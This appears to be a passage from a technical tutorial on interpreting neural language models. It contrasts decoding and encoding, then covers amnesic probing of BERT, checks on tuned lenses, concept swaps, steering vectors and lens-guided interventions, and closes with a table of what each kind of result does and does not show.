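Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that a decoder that maps brain activity back to the stimulus can't be a model of what the brain does, because the brain maps the stimulus to actions. "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation," they write. Similarly, perfectly recovering a network's input from its hidden states doesn't mean the network ever reconstructs that input itself.

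Predicting in the causal direction isn't enough to measure causal effects either. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, demonstrate this with two invented brains in which all relationships are linear and known, and in which the researcher has unlimited data. In the first, a stimulus such as the brightness of an image affects four regions:

| Region | True effect of the stimulus | Encoding weight | Decoding weight, all regions | Decoding weight, without V |
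|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| D | −2 | −2 | 0 | −0.14 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.14 |
| T | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.14 |

The encoding model recovers every effect. The full decoder gives D, C and T no weight because they add nothing beyond V. Without V, the decoder gives C a negative weight, although a brighter image raises C's activity.

In the second example, activity in four regions affects performance on a motor task, and both encoding and decoding models can be misleading. Region T improves performance with an effect of 1, but its encoding weight is −0.2 and its weight in the full decoder is 0. Region D has no effect on performance but has the largest encoding weight in magnitude, −2.4. Only the encoding model for the stimulus gives the right answers.

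That result relies on the experimenter choosing the stimulus, so it seems to favor token-to-state prediction only in that setting. In ordinary text, the current token is correlated with the tokens before it. Suppose the current token $x$ and the previous token $w$ are each 1 or −1 and agree 80% of the time, and that a coordinate of the hidden state equals $w$. The correlation between $x$ and the coordinate is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so the current token explains $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the coordinate's variance without affecting the coordinate. If we replaced the current token at random and ran the model again, the share would fall to zero. The ordinary $R^2$ still correctly describes the text, but only the version with random tokens measures the current token's effect.

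### What changes when we can alter the network

A network is easier to study this way than a brain if its weights and hidden states are available. Brain recordings are noisy and miss most neurons, but researchers can record every number in a network's hidden states. In a standard transformer, all information from the input must pass through each layer's hidden states to reach the output, so a complete record of one layer at all positions has no missing region like V.

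Most readouts use the state at only one position, but the states at other positions can also affect the output. Because coordinates are correlated with one another and the remaining layers aren't linear, the weights of a fitted readout aren't causal effects, even with complete data.

The larger advantage is that we can change a hidden state and run the rest of the model. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup use this kind of change to define the effect of the stimulus on region D in the first invented brain. Forcing the stimulus to 5 changes D's average activity from 0 to −10. Neuroscientists can rarely control activity inside a brain this precisely. As He and colleagues note, having this control in artificial networks avoids some of the problems with decoders.

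### Removing information

The simplest intervention is to remove what a readout found and check whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test for BERT. If a linear probe reads a property along the direction $w$, we can remove that direction from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

For $h = (10a, b)$, a readout of $b$ uses the direction $w = (0, 1)$, and removing that direction from $h$ leaves $(10a, 0)$. If the model still predicts the next token as well as before, the remaining layers didn't need $b$ in that place.

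One direction is seldom enough for a property with many possible values. Elazar and colleagues used an algorithm called INLP, which trains a probe, removes its directions, and repeats this on what remains until no new probe does better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. As another, they supplied the correct labels and retrained the output step to see whether the missing property accounted for the damage.

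The table shows the results for the last layer when BERT can see all the words, including the one it predicts. Its accuracy before any removal is 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
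| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to show that this holds in general, but phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that a probe can read and the output step doesn't need. Part of speech mattered most for function words. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to fill in masked words, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 66 percentage points for determiners such as "the" and by only 9 for nouns. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

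The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. In the masked version, removing phrase starts did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends at layer 6. Basic part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only toward the last layers. A property is therefore not always easiest to read at the layers where the model depends on it most.

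### How much did the removal destroy?

BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and added two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average hidden state of that class and the average of the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the classes while changing the hidden states relatively little.

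The table shows word accuracy after each kind of removal, again compared with about 94% before it:

| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | Mean projection | Random, same number as mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

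With INLP, random removal was more harmful than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results can't show that BERT uses them. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal was more harmful for all three. The original conclusion about these properties is therefore still supported, but the effects are much smaller. Removing syntactic relations causes a drop of 7 to 15 points with the newer methods, compared with 87 in the original study.

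A drop after removal can still come from something correlated with the property. For example, a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, so removing one may remove some of the other. Supplying the correct labels helps check for this. In the newer study, doing so brought accuracy to about 97% with either of the newer methods, although the output step had also been retrained.

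If removing a property from a layer doesn't lower the model's accuracy, the model may still use that property. It may have used the property in an earlier layer or have a second copy elsewhere. A linear removal method also leaves nonlinear information in place. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy, so the model could evidently rebuild much of the missing information.

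Removing information tests whether the model needs it. Barez and colleagues contrast removal with activation patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one run into another. If the second run's output shifts toward the first run's property, the copied part contains information about that property, and the model uses that information.

### Do tuned lenses rely on the same features as the model?

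Belrose and colleagues used removal to test the tuned lens. They searched for the directions on which the lens's predictions depend most, measuring the influence of a direction $v$ by

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(h_{-v})\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the lens, and $h_{-v}$ is the hidden state with its component along $v$ set to its dataset average. After finding the most influential direction, they looked for the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the model's own hidden states and measured the effect on its output.

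At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction in the experiment strongly affected the lens while having little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't get its predictions from features the model doesn't use.

They also tested whether an intervention changes the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. For example, an intervention that doubles the probability of "dog" in the lens should also make "dog" more likely in the model. They replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, then compared the changes in log probabilities. In Pythia 160M, the changes became more similar with depth, and at every layer the tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat better than the logit lens did.

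However, neither test shows that the layer already represents the token the lens gives. In the earlier Kyoto example, the tuned lens shows "yen" at a layer that represents "Japan". Removing the "Japan" direction would make "yen" less likely in both the lens and the model, so the lens would pass even though "yen" is the wrong label for what the layer represents.

### Swapping one concept for another

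Testing the label requires a more specific intervention. Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to remove concepts from hidden states (ablation) and to exchange one concept for another (coordinate swaps). Both are possible because the lens has a direction for every vocabulary token.

Suppose the model is answering a question about the color of Mars, and the directions for "Mars" and "Neptune" are $v_M$ and $v_N$. We can write the hidden state as a combination of the two plus a remainder $r$ at right angles to both, and then exchange the coefficients:

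$$h = \alpha v_M + \beta v_N + r \quad\longrightarrow\quad h' = \beta v_M + \alpha v_N + r$$

If $v_M = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_N = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3, 0, 5)$, then $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 0$ and $r = (0, 0, 5)$. The swapped state is $(1.8, 2.4, 5)$. Ablating "Mars" would instead leave $(0, 0, 5)$.

If the ablation makes "red" less likely, the model may have needed the concept, or the ablation may have damaged the hidden state more generally. The swap is a more specific test because a model that works out the color from the planet should then answer "blue", which general damage is unlikely to produce.

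The change from "red" to "blue" is better evidence than a higher probability of "Neptune" would be, because it requires later layers to use the planet to compute something else. The Jacobian lens defines each direction by its average effect on the score of its own token, so we would expect some increase for "Neptune" by construction.

### Can a lens predict where steering works?

Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state to change the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests whether the accuracy of the logit lens at a layer predicts how well this works. To steer toward an answer such as "Paris", it subtracts the average hidden state of prompts with other answers from the average for prompts with that answer:

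$$d_l = \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{target}} - \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{other}}$$

It then adds $d_l$ to the hidden states of the other prompts and measures the increase in the probability of the target answer. In Gemma-2-2B, adding the "Paris" vector at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". The vector had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer, where the logit lens never gave the right answer.

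Across 24 sets of questions with two possible answers, the highest lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect well, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Some of this correlation comes from sets where both numbers are near zero. Among sets with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but at least 0.84 in three others, two of which have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

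Lens accuracy and steering effects both tend to rise toward the end of a model, so depth explains some of the correlation between them across layers. After controlling for layer number, the correlation in Gemma was still 0.51 over five broader types of question, but it was no longer statistically significant for geography alone.

A trained probe was much worse than the logit lens for choosing a layer to steer. It classified answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, including early layers where steering did nothing. The tuned lens was also worse for four of the five types of question. For those four, steering at the logit lens's best layer achieved at least 99.7% of the largest possible effect, compared with between −2% and 88% at the tuned lens's best layer. Geography was the exception, where the tuned lens's layer achieved 100% compared with 0.1% for the logit lens's.

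The explanation is that the unembedding reads a vector added to the residual stream at a late layer almost directly. If $C$ is the logit lens without the softmax, the effect is roughly

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

The lens and the steering method both depend on whether the answer is already in the unembedding's format. A translator or a trained probe can decode other formats, but the model doesn't apply either one to the added vector.

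This makes the logit lens useful for choosing where to steer toward a token, but it is weaker evidence of what information the model uses. The difference between averages is only one direction, and later layers may use the same information in another form, so an early layer could be essential to the answer even if steering there fails.

The forecast also has exceptions. For one set about odd and even numbers, the lens accuracy was 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003 because the vector didn't point toward the word "odd". For a set about gender, the accuracy was 0.50 and the increase was 0.012. The vector pointed toward "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase, according to the study.

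### The most visible place may not be the best place to intervene

Pettyjohn and colleagues found a more direct conflict between the results of reading a model and those of changing it. They applied their OmniLens method to six kinds of vector in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including the inputs and outputs of attention and feed-forward steps, and measured how often toxic words appeared in the lens predictions. They then subtracted a direction associated with toxic words from each kind of vector and measured the toxicity of the model's text.

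The outputs of the feed-forward steps showed the least toxicity in the lens, but changing them reduced the text's toxicity the most. The inputs to these steps scored high in the lens, but changing them made the text more toxic. This may be because the input passes through a nonlinear function, so subtracting a direction from it can have unpredictable effects, while a change to the output is added directly to the residual stream.

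Across the six kinds of vector, the rank correlation between visibility and the effect of intervening was −0.43. With six items, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 40% of the time, so this result doesn't establish that visible places are generally bad targets. It does show that the most visible place isn't always the best target. The best targets also differed between this model and GPT-2.

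In another of their experiments, a lens did help find a good target. To try to improve answers to questions that require two linked facts, they added a vector that represents the missing information. At a deliberately strong setting, the layer chosen with OmniLens gave 61% of the largest possible improvement in the 8B model and 82% in the 70B model, compared with 34% and 66% when they always used the last layer. Researchers can use a lens to choose where to intervene, but they still have to compare that choice with others.

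### Results and permitted conclusions

| Result | Permitted conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A lens gives the model's final answer at an intermediate layer | This readout can already extract the answer | Whether the layer represents the answer or something that predicts it |
| A probe reads a property well and passes its controls | The property is present in a format the probe can use | Whether later layers use it |
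| A probe fails | This type of probe can't extract the property from the available data | Whether the property is present in another format |
| The current token explains most of the variance | Most of the variation between hidden states follows the token | Whether the small remainder determines the output, and whether the token causes the variation |
| The current token explains little of the variance | Most of the variation follows something else | Whether a readout can still identify the token |
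| A search recovers the prompt exactly | The hidden states distinguish this prompt from the alternatives | Whether the model can use the differences |
| Removing a property does more harm than removing random directions | The remaining layers depend on something in the removed directions | Whether they depend on the property or on something correlated with it |
| Removing a property does no harm | The remaining layers don't need the removed information at that point | Whether the model used it earlier or has another copy |
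| Swapping two concepts changes the answer as predicted | The model uses these directions as the concepts' labels suggest, on the tested prompts | Whether the same holds on other prompts |
| Adding a vector produces the desired output | The vector is enough to change the output | Whether the model normally produces the output this way |
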